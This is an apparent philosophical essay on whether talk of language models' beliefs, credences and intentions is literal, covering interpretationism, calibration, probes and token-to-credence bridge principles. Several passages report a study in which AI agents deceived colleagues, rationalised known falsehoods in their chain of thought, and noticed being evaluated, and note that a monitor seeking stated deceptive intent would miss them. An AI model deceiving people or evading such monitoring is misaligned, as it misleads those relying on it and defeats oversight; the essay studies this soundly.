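A navigator can find a ship's position by treating the sky as a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works, but the navigator doesn't think the sphere exists. Someone can use the intentional stance the same way, and say "the agent wants to avoid Bob" only because it helps predict the agent's next message.

A banknote is real money if every shop accepts it and would go on accepting it tomorrow. Nothing more is required. Interpretationists think belief is similar. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, roughly define a system as having beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, enough successful prediction makes the attribution true.

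Only the navigator's attitude makes an attribution non-literal. An interpretationist who says that the agent wants to avoid Bob means it as literally as she would if she said it about Alice. Someone with the navigator's attitude also makes a factual claim, that treating the agent as if it wanted to avoid Bob gives good predictions. But that claim is about a method, and it would be true whether or not the agent wants anything.

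Interpretationism is a theory of what beliefs are, and a researcher doesn't need to accept it to speak literally about a model's beliefs. People asked for water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Similarly, a researcher who has never heard of interpretationism may mean "the model believes that Paris is in France" literally. If the theory is right, her sentence may be true for reasons she never thought about.

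In 1979, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered when to describe machines in mental terms. Lederman and Mahowald quote him as saying that attributing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine" as it would about a human being. He called it useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy thought such descriptions were most straightforward for simple machines like thermostats, but most useful for machines whose inner workings are hard to see.

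An attribution can meet one of McCarthy's two conditions, legitimacy and usefulness, without meeting the other. Someone who uses the intentional stance only as a tool needs an attribution to be useful, and doesn't care whether it carries the same information as it would about a person. A literal reading is much closer to McCarthy's legitimacy condition, which does require the same information. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" might be legitimate but not useful, because it is just as easy to say that the thermostat will turn on the heating.

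### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to argue that language models may really have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the rival idea that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no thoughts of its own. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. They argue that this idea can explain even how a model writes a new, meaningful sentence, because the model takes the words and the ways of combining them from human text.

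New names are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have copied the reference from its training text.

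The reference might instead come from the intentions of the people who trained the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer. Lederman and Mahowald find none of these suggestions fully convincing. If a random text generator had produced the same prompt, for example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, even though nobody meant anything by the prompt. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising option for defenders of the library view.

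It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This description also lets us predict answers to new questions. For example, the model should answer "Arras" if asked where Marion Starlight was born.

Interpretationists don't accept every such explanation. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more accurately what the apple would do in other situations. An apple that wanted to reach the ground should also find its way off a table. But explaining why someone bought a coffee in terms of the biology of their cells would be far more complicated than saying they wanted coffee, and not much more accurate.

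Lederman and Mahowald claim only that it is reasonable to give interpretationism some credence. Suppose Priya is 30% confident in it. She thinks there is a 40% chance that models have beliefs and intentions if interpretationism is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so her overall confidence that they have them is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.19. If the Robespierre case leads her to raise the 40% to 80% and she changes nothing else, her overall confidence becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31.

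A critic might reply that the model only continues the text as a person following the instructions would, which predicts the same answers without attributing any intention to the model. But to work out what that person would write next, we have to suppose that they intend the name to stand for Robespierre. The critic still uses the intention to make the prediction, and denies only that it belongs to the model.

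### A stance that fits people too

Figdor objects to using the intentional stance to separate human cases from non-human ones because people also take it towards each other. Alice's friends predict what she will do from what she wants, and we predict what her agent will do in the same way. So saying that the agent has a goal "only in the sense of the intentional stance" doesn't yet distinguish it from Alice. Anyone who wants to read "has a goal" literally for Alice but not for the agent has to add that Alice has something the agent lacks.

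Jessica doubts that any non-arbitrary line separates systems that really have beliefs from systems we find it convenient to treat as if they did. She writes that even in decision theory, nobody observes a person's "real" beliefs, and researchers instead rely on the probabilities people give when asked.

The philosopher Keith Frankish, whose view Jessica summarises, distinguishes language models from people. He thinks that attributing one desire to a language model, to play a game of human-like chat, is enough to get all the predictive power of the intentional stance. A chatbot that asks for its own blog is making a move in that game. People's words are different because much of their other behaviour backs them up, as when someone who says it will rain also takes an umbrella and brings in the washing.

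This line is easier to draw for a chatbot than for an agent. Alice's agent talks about her calendar and also accepts and declines meetings in it. Frankish could reply that this is still very little compared with everything a person does. But his contrast is about how many beliefs and desires we have reason to attribute, and "desire" can have the same sense on both sides of the contrast.

### Papers that appeal to Dennett

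Hase and colleagues begin their paper on models' beliefs by granting that models may not have beliefs "in the same sense that people do". They then borrow Dennett's remark that you could call a raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief and still draw the same inferences about what the raccoon will do. They say they want to speak of models' beliefs in Dennett's "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)" sense.

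Dennett's point was that the raccoon's state might as well be called a belief, so using the word in his bland sense is not a disclaimer. That sense leaves out some things people associate with believing, such as being able to put the belief into words, but it applies to people as well as raccoons. Hase and colleagues also defend the word by arguing that stricter definitions would exclude many beliefs that people really have, which would be irrelevant if they were using it in a special sense for machines.

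Hase and colleagues tested whether models follow the logic of belief. A model that comes to believe that vipers are vertebrates should also believe that they have brains, but shouldn't change its mind about whether they are venomous. The researchers edited models to change one answer at a time and checked which other answers changed. Many of the connections they found made no sense. Their title asks whether models *have* beliefs, and they answer that models are like believers only to a limited extent, which is how an interpretationist would describe the result. Someone using the stance only as a tool would conclude instead that the tool works badly on these models.

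*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is more explicit. It defines whether, and to what degree, a system has a belief by how well attributing that belief predicts the system's behavior. This is a form of interpretationism in which belief comes in degrees, and it makes the paper's attributions literal.

Taraz and colleagues cite Dennett for the opposite purpose. They write that attributing a goal to an agent based on the first half of a run helps them predict the second half far better, and that this usually held in their experiments. They therefore use human terms, while "making no claim about the mental states they would denote in a human". So readers can't tell from a citation of Dennett alone whether researchers mean their mental terms literally.

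### How far a disclaimer goes

Suppose researchers running a housing survey define a "family" as everyone who lives at the same address. They can then report that the average family in a student district has five members, and nobody should object. But if they conclude that students there enjoy the support of a large family, they have gone back to the ordinary meaning of the word, and their conclusion doesn't follow from their definition, even if they sincerely meant it.

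The same test works for *Trilemma*. Taraz and colleagues say that an agent attempts to deceive another if it systematically tries to make the other believe something false, a definition that doesn't mention intent. Of the 135 agents that went after the review, 41 made claims that contradicted something they had read, and 66 others gave a true but misleading reason. If we replace "deceived" with its definition, we can still conclude that 107 of the 135 agents misled their colleagues without being instructed to.

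Other findings are harder to translate. For the open-weight models, Taraz and colleagues could read the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. They write, "Agents notice their deception, but then argue it away." In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims, the agent had written beforehand that the claim was false. In 18 of these, it then argued the doubt away, for example by deciding that the claim was just a positive way of putting the facts. Taraz and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, the psychological term for reasoning that is biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants.

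This could also be a claim about text. "Notices" might mean that the chain of thought contains a statement that the claim is false, and "argues it away" might mean that a later statement describes the claim as acceptable. The AI judge that classified the cases looked for statements like these. The paper's practical warning also holds on this reading, because a monitor that searches for a stated intention to deceive will miss an agent whose chain of thought ends with a statement that it is being honest.

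But a few remarks go further. Taraz and colleagues write that the agents "rarely experience this as deception". They also doubt that the agents deceive in the strict philosophical sense, because motivated reasoning makes it contested whether they are aware of the falsehood. If the paper's mental words were only about behaviour and text, there would be no awareness to contest. Researchers who disclaim literal mental descriptions still make them if they go on to describe what the agents experience or are aware of.

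Taraz and colleagues have a better defence than that man. They admit that the chain of thought fluctuates a lot, and that it is often hard to establish whether an agent holds a specific belief at a given moment. Their disclaimer may mean only that they don't claim the agents have everything that accompanies deception in humans, including whatever it feels like. They could then still claim that the agents literally notice things, in a more limited sense. The disclaimer does rule out reading "deceive" as a claim about intent, since the paper defines the word otherwise and mostly keeps to that definition. But it can't rule out a literal reading of "notice" and "experience", which the paper uses in its conclusions without defining them.

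### Asking researchers what they mean

Reading individual papers is a slow way to find out how a field uses its words. Ibrahim and Cheng's count of human-like terms in research articles shows how common the terms are, but it doesn't distinguish literal from figurative uses. Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether models know things and which definitions of knowledge they accept. The answers are better evidence of what researchers mean, but someone who accepts a definition of knowledge may still write "the model knows" as shorthand. Neither team asked researchers what they had meant by a sentence they had published.

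A more useful survey would ask researchers which inferences they accept. Wilson gives a good example, though not from a survey. Someone who hallucinates is presumably thinking. Researchers constantly say that language models hallucinate, but they don't agree that a hallucinating model is thinking. So for many of them the word has lost one of its ordinary implications, as we should expect if it has acquired a technical sense. A survey could also ask whether a model that is confident of an answer must believe it, or whether a model that knows a fact must have some reason for it. If most researchers rejected such inferences, that would count strongly against the literal reading.

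### Complaints about the wording

Complaints about flattering names are much older than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. The program would run the same if that part were called G0034. McDermott recommended that programmers use the dull name and see whether they could persuade anyone that G0034 understood something. He thought a flattering name was most likely to mislead the programmer.

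*Lessons from a Chimp* makes a similar complaint about the finding that models "know" when someone is evaluating them, which rested on their sorting transcripts better than chance. The paper points out that an image-recognition program can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. A model that can sort transcripts might also recognise a test of itself, but showing this would take a different experiment. Taraz and colleagues have some evidence of that kind, since their agents often wrote during a run that they might be in an evaluation.

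*Lessons from a Chimp* partly blames the intentional stance for such mistakes. In the early 20th century, crowds believed a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic because he tapped out the right answers with his hoof. His trainer was unknowingly showing him when to stop. Assuming that Hans knew arithmetic predicted his answers very well as long as the trainer was there. How far the stance can be trusted therefore depends on the range of situations in which people test it. Interpretationists agree, since they require a good explanation to hold in situations that didn't occur.

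Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to match words to evidence in research on models that seem to deceive, scheme or resist being switched off. They distinguish three levels:

| Level | What a study at this level can show about deception |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | Under stated conditions, the model's output fits a definition of deception a certain share of the time. |
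| Functional | The output reliably has some effect, such as leaving people with false beliefs. |
| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor, inside or outside the model, causes the behaviour. |

Gupta and colleagues say that people often take this field's terms to describe causes inside a model when the methods have established only how the model behaves. Even behaviour can be hard to measure. In research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely, AI judges usually score the outputs. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same outputs with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

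These levels don't correspond to literal and non-literal uses. Researchers might find the exact circuit that makes a model give false answers without showing that the model intends anything. And an interpretationist would accept purely behavioural evidence of an intention if it covered a wide enough range of situations. Gupta and colleagues partly allow for this, because they count behaviour as evidence at the causal-mechanistic level if it stays directed at the same objective when the incentives change.

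### Who has to be reading literally?

People who accuse a paper of overclaiming aren't always reading it literally, though the complaint about "know" might give that impression. McDermott could object to a name inside a program because of what it would lead people to think, even though a name isn't a sentence and doesn't claim anything, true or false.

Jessica's complaint is also mostly about readers. She worries that it has become hard to tell whether a human term is an aid to prediction, a scientific claim or a marketing device, and that people are bad at noticing when they slip from reasoning "as if" a description were true to believing it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) lists several critics with similar concerns, including some who fear that such language will distort moral judgements about AI or the laws that govern it. The journal *Nature Reviews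 Physics* recommended editing such language out of papers.

Keller and Eisenmann reply that such measures rest on a widespread belief that models are too unlike people for any human term to fit. They argue that thinking and understanding come in degrees, so failing some tasks that people can do doesn't show that a model has no understanding. This is a good answer to someone who says the attributions are false, but not to an editor who thinks an attribution will mislead the public even if it is true. For a similar reason, a doctor may avoid telling a patient that a test was "positive" when the patient will hear it as good news.

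We can tell these complaints apart by what would satisfy the critic. If a clear definition or a duller word would be enough, the critic is worried about how readers will understand the word. Jessica suggests writing "fake thinking trace" or "so-called reasoning", and neither change requires a new experiment. If the critic wants more evidence for the sentence as it stands, she is treating it as a claim that evidence could support. *Lessons from a Chimp* asks for such evidence. It says that an agent deceives only if it privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts, and that researchers should be careful with the word when experiments can't establish that the agent does so. Gupta and colleagues want authors to define "deception" in each study, and they also want claims about intent to count as unsupported without the right kind of evidence.

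So in the complaint about "know", it is the critic who reads the word literally. *Lessons from a Chimp* considers the objection that researchers don't think today's systems are scheming. It grants that this may be true of many or even most of them in private, but replies that almost all their papers use language implying that they do think so. If both points are right, many researchers are publishing sentences whose literal meaning they don't believe. That would be a strange way to write a scientific paper, and it is at least as likely that some of them mean "scheming" in a weaker sense that their critics have missed.

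### Earning a place by predicting

The best defence of mental words is that researchers would predict less without them. McCarthy argued in 1983, in a passage Jessica quotes, for describing machines in human terms where no other description would be as convenient. If a machine may do something that we can't foresee in detail but could later explain by a goal, he thought we have to say it is trying to reach that goal. "Alice's agent is trying to keep her away from Bob" covers refusing a coin toss, inventing qualifications for the review and using George's task as an excuse, more briefly than any list of particular outputs would.

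Some mental words do this better than others. In the main experiment in *Trilemma*, 11 of the 20 agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement, while every agent that ran on Kimi K3 made at least one. In the experiment with George, GPT-5.6 Sol used his task as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs and Kimi K3 in no more than two, the opposite of what we would expect if GPT-5.6 Sol were honest and Kimi K3 dishonest. Part of the difference may come from the stricter confidentiality instructions in that experiment. Still, the goal of avoiding Bob helps to explain what happened in both experiments, while the supposed character traits fit only the first.

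Successful prediction can't show which word to use, either. By Dennett's own account, someone who wrote "registration" instead of "belief" would draw all the same inferences about the raccoon. An ordinary word like "belief" is convenient because readers already know what to infer from it. But ordinary words can also lead readers to infer things that no one has tested, such as that Alice's agent will be embarrassed if Dan finds out what it did.

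## Whether attributions read literally would be true

Read literally, "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" can fail to be true in two ways. The model may have no credences at all, in which case every attribution of this kind is false, or at least untrue, however careful the measurements were. Or it may have a credence in the proposition other than 0.75, such as 0.6 or 0.9.

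If models have no credences, it is also false that one model is more confident than another, or that a model declined a question because its confidence was low. Findings about calibration could still be true, though, since calibration doesn't require a mind.

In 2024, Keeling and Street concluded that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence was inconclusive. They also thought that even if models have credences, researchers' methods might measure them incorrectly.

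### Inferring credences from abilities

When people say they are fairly sure of something, that is normally good evidence that they are. Keeling and Street don't rely on such reports from models, because a model trained to mimic human text might produce them whether or not it had any confidence to report.

They find an inference to the best explanation more promising. A doctor reasons this way when she concludes that a child has measles because measles would best explain the rash and fever. Some models can move through a simulated environment with typed commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout from the feedback they received. Perhaps the best explanation is that these models have internal states that amount to credences, or degrees of confidence, about where things are.

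Keeling and Street think this argument is hasty, because a model might manage the task by using statistical patterns in language. But they find some support for the argument in work with probes. A probe is a small, separate program that tries to predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity while the model processes the statement. Probes do better than chance, so the activity must contain information about truth.

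A probe might distinguish true statements from false ones without detecting a belief. If a model happened to have stronger desires about true propositions than about false ones, a probe could identify the true ones by detecting those desires. Even a belief-like state might not be a credence, which assigns a number to a proposition. It might only classify statements as true or false.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 3 has since narrowed both gaps. They changed an internal state that comes in degrees, and this mostly affected the model's confidence rather than its readiness to decline. A mere desire to answer would explain that result less well. But they studied only the model's confidence in its own answers to multiple-choice questions, and people have credences about much more than that.

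The inference also depends on a theory of what credences are. Keeling and Street assume that a state is a credence because of what it does, and that a computer's states can do the same things. Someone who agrees with Searle that running a program is never enough for a mind will reject the conclusion whatever the experimental results. But one can accept the assumption for credences without accepting it for pain or other conscious experiences.

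### Arguments from how models are made

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models learn entirely by predicting tokens, any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model could be confident that "Fincher" follows "David" but not that Fincher directed anything, and most of the attributions in research papers would be false.

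Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street (2025) reply to arguments of this type in *Deflating Deflationism*. They say that an explanation in terms of training or mechanism makes a mental explanation unnecessary only if the two compete and the first is better, and that often the two don't compete. Activity in Maria's brain explains why she picked up her umbrella, but so does her belief that it would rain. Predicting tokens is also such a general task that it includes many others. For example, being able to reason helps in completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

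Explaining a model's answers in terms of tokens isn't clearly better than explaining them in terms of beliefs. The token explanation fits anything a model might write, so it doesn't help anyone predict which questions the model will get right. Saying that the model believes Fincher directed *Fight Club* does help, because we can infer from it how the model will probably answer other questions about the film.

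Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some arguments from training succeed. If a model says it is in pain, the descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain the remark completely. The same may be true when a model says it is 75% sure, which is another reason not to base the case that models have credences on such remarks.

A mistake doesn't always show that a model lacks the relevant ability or belief. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as letters, so the mistake is more like bad eyesight than an inability to count. People also sometimes fail to use beliefs they have. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah's Ark.

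This is a good defence of the claim that models have beliefs, but a weaker defence of the claim that a model has a particular credence. A model can have a credence of 0.75 and still slip occasionally. But if the measured number changes whenever the question changes, it is hard to say which number is the credence, or whether the model has one.

### Deep and shallow concepts

Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" mental concepts, such as belief, which apply to a system because of how it behaves, from "deep" ones, which depend on how it is built. The difference is similar to that between being a mousetrap and being a fish. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whatever it is made of, but a dolphin isn't a fish even though it swims like one, because being a fish depends on anatomy and ancestry. If belief is shallow, "the model believes that Paris is in France" may be true even if the model works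 nothing like a brain.

Grzankowski and colleagues also think that a system needs much less to have beliefs, desires and knowledge than to have conscious experience. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief, on which a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and has the effects beliefs usually have. They admit that this account may leave out part of what human belief involves, but argue that a model with such a state would still have something genuinely mental, which they call "F-belief". They also argue that speakers could legitimately say such a model has beliefs, as long as they make clear that they mean F-belief.

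If human belief involves more than Fodor's account includes, a model could have beliefs in Fodor's sense while "the model believes that Paris is in France" remained false in the ordinary sense. Most research papers don't make clear which sense of "believes" is meant.

Shevlin's distinction may also help less with confidence than with belief. Keeling and Street think that when researchers attribute a credence, or degree of confidence, to a model, they mean a state that causes its behaviour, and whether the model has such a state depends at least partly on what happens inside it. For a behaviourist, credence is as shallow as a concept can be, since it only summarises choices.

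### Temperature and sampling

Even if models have credences, a model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to them, because the model might have stated a different number on another run. Keeling and Street suggest that people are somewhat similar. Someone with a credence of 0.95 may say "94%" or "96%", and we would learn more by asking several times. Researchers can also ask a model several times, or count how often it repeats an answer, but the results depend on settings that the researchers choose.

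One setting is the temperature, *T*. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token, called a logit. The formula that turns logits into probabilities is

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = *e*<sup>*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*</sup>,

where *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the logit of token *k* and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible answers, "Fincher" with a logit of 2 and "Coppola" with a logit of 0.

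| Temperature | Calculation | Probability of "Fincher" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *e*<sup>4</sup> / (*e*<sup>4</sup> + 1) | 0.98 |
| 1 | *e*<sup>2</sup> / (*e*<sup>2</sup> + 1) | 0.88 |
| 2 | *e* / (*e* + 1) | 0.73 |

In 100 runs of the same model, a researcher would get "Fincher" about 98, 88 or 73 times, depending on a setting that the user can change. If the model has a credence, it presumably comes from the model's weights and not from that setting.

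The sampling method can distort the count too. In top-*p* sampling, the program keeps only the fewest top-ranked tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold *p*. If "Fincher" has a probability of 0.40, "Coppola" 0.35 and "Tarantino" 0.25, a threshold of 0.7 removes Tarantino and raises Fincher's probability to 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. A threshold of 0.3 leaves only Fincher, so the model gives the same answer every time and looks completely certain.

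Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid both distortions. Models are usually trained at a temperature of 1, so that is a natural setting, and a threshold of 1 keeps every token. But removing the distortions doesn't show that the resulting frequency is a credence. If a model outputs "Fincher" in 88% of undistorted runs, we still need a reason to think it is 88% confident, and Keeling and Street could not find one.

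### Why repeated answers might reflect confidence

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) may supply part of the missing reason in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured a model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, and compared it with how often that group's answer was right.

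They ran more than 650 such evaluations. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Posttrained models were often overconfident. Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. Pretrained models were underconfident here, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of their answers.

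Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good results by how pretraining works. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The part of its average penalty that depends on this number is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

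If it lowered the probability to 0.6, this would fall to

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673.

Pretraining should therefore push the model towards being well calibrated, as long as the correction is easy to learn. But a model writes one token at a time, so to make every wording of "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the answer's first token. To do that, it needs information about how likely it is to end up saying "Paris" in some form. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the model must "know" this before it starts, by which they mean roughly that a small addition to the network could compute it.

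Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding small trainable components to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and training these components to predict the models' own answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This would explain why reasoning spoils calibration, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation. They fully prove only one step of their explanation, that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would reduce its penalty. They support the other steps with proofs of weaker claims and with the experiments.

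Keeling and Street wanted a reason to think that the share of a model's responses giving an answer matches the model's credence in that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to think that this share matches how often the model is right. That isn't enough to show that the model has credences, since a table of past rainfall can be well calibrated without believing anything. But unlike the table, the model in their explanation has an internal state that reflects how likely each answer is and affects what it writes. This state is a reasonable candidate for a credence, though it may only be information about what the model is going to say.

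### From tokens to propositions

Researchers who read a model's output probabilities directly don't need to sample. But those probabilities belong to tokens, so researchers need a bridge principle to infer credences in propositions from them, and Keeling and Street consider three such principles.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "probably" 0.12, and all other tokens 0.03.

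| Bridge principle | The model's credence is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the probability of "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Additive | the total for "Yes" and everything that means the same | 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65 |
| Normalised | that total, divided by the combined total for yes and no | 0.65 / 0.85 ≈ 0.76 |

The simple principle fails because lowercase "yes" is just as affirmative as "Yes". The additive principle fixes that, but it treats irrelevant tokens as evidence of doubt. If the model had given another 0.10 of probability to "triangle" and less to "Yes", the principle would assign it a lower credence, although "triangle" has nothing to do with Fincher.

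The normalised principle excludes tokens like "triangle" for that reason. But it also excludes "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express opinions about whether he directed the film. Suppose another model gives "unlikely" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.02. According to the normalised principle, its credence that he directed the film is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75, even though it would answer "unlikely" nine times out of ten.

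Counting "unlikely" as a fraction of a yes, say 0.2, would give this model a much more sensible credence of (0.06 + 0.2 × 0.90) / 0.98, or about 0.24. But Keeling and Street object that the probability of a word and the confidence it expresses are different scales, with no obvious way to combine them. A model that consistently expresses doubt by always answering "50%" would get the same credence as one that contradicts itself by answering "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half.

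Rewording the question is a problem for every bridge principle. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask about the same proposition, but a model may give "Yes" a different probability after each. Researchers could average over several wordings, as Scherrer and colleagues did in their moral survey, but Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to think that the average reflects a credence. People's survey answers also depend on the wording. We don't conclude from this that people have no opinions, but we might conclude that their opinions aren't precise enough to report as 76%.

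### Defining credence

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by the same formula as the normalised principle, and deliberately leave out answers like "probably". People should say "I am certain" only when their credence is high. If such phrases counted towards a model's credence, we could not separately ask whether the model uses them correctly. Hofweber and colleagues suggest treating "I am quite sure that *p*" as "*p*, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first part as assent.

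That works for a model that says it is sure, because removing the comment leaves "*p*", but it doesn't work for "unlikely", which contains no plain yes or no. Hofweber and colleagues would have to say that the model that nearly always answers "unlikely" has a credence of 0.75 and describes that credence badly.

Hofweber and colleagues partly answer Keeling and Street's worry. Keeling and Street want evidence of a state that might exist whatever the output probabilities are. Hofweber and colleagues instead define a model's strength of belief in terms of those probabilities, at least for the beliefs its answers reveal. If they are right, measuring the output probabilities of any model that has beliefs comes close to measuring its credences, and many published attributions are probably about right. But this definition makes the problem of rewording worse, because it uses the question "Is it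 the case that *p*?", and it is hard to see why a model's credence should consist in its response to that wording alone.

The definition also allows a model's credences to be incoherent, since questions about a proposition and its negation are separate prompts. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film and 0.5 that he didn't. Hofweber and colleagues still count these as credences, but irrational ones if the model has been trained to be truthful. They cite a result by the philosopher James Joyce that shows what is wrong with incoherent credences. We can measure how far credences are from the truth by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

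| Credences that he did and that he didn't | Total gap if he did | Total gap if he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way. Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that posttrained models may have beliefs but that pretrained models generally don't. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that repeated answers are well calibrated mainly in pretrained models. If both are right, repeated answers are best calibrated in models that generally have no credences to measure.

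### Four tests for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model has no obvious use for money. Researchers can, however, inspect and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

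The representation should be mostly accurate about things the model can be expected to know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that could tell true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

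Coherence is one test of whether a model represents statements as true or false. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a coherent believer assigns to even and to odd should add up to 1. However, a representation of something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe, could pass the same tests.

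**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly a practical demand. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them.

The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers test this by changing the representation and checking whether the model's answers change, as Marks and Tegmark did when they made models treat false statements as true.

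Hofweber and colleagues treat incoherence as a fault in a believer, while Herrmann and Levinstein treat too much of it as a reason not to speak of beliefs at all. This disagreement affects how many attributions are true. If a model assigns wildly inconsistent probabilities to a proposition and its negation, it has irrational credences according to Hofweber and colleagues, but may have no credences at all according to Herrmann and Levinstein.

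Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained probes on the main stream of activity running through a network and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well, and pushing the activity in the directions identified by the probes reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. When the training data were diverse, the direction that marked truth was consistent across topics.

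Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal kind of functionalism. Their result is much better evidence than Keeling and Street had, because it covers use as well as accuracy. It supports "the model believes that Paris is in France" more directly than "the model is 75% confident", because a direction that separates true from false may not give the right degrees of confidence in between. Moderate coherence is also a particular problem for attributing exact numbers.

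### Belief or acceptance?

A barrister who doesn't believe that her client is innocent may still accept the claim for the length of the trial. She argues from it, works out what follows from it and avoids contradicting it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, ask how a probe could tell acceptance from belief. Like belief, acceptance guides what someone says, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it could pass much the same tests.

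Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each responds to change. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. Acceptance depends on the stakes, so a barrister may accept a claim in court but say what she really thinks at home, where her case won't be affected. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe how a model behaves as the evidence and the stakes vary in order to interpret what they find inside its network.

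Some of that work now exists. Smolin and Wilder's experiments varied the thresholds and costs, which changed the stakes but not the evidence. A single number for each case predicted the most capable models' decisions well, which it should not have done if the models had merely accepted whatever the stakes made convenient. The stakes were imaginary, so this isn't conclusive, but it is the right kind of evidence for belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* also found a systematic structure in models' choices that the models' own explanations only partly described.

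Probes may still be useful despite Friedman and Duede's objection, because behaviour alone might not distinguish a model that believes something from one that has learned to talk like a believer. An internal state that carries the same information in every setting, and that changes the model's decisions when researchers change it, would be better evidence of belief than either probes or behaviour alone.

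### What models make of "I don't believe it"

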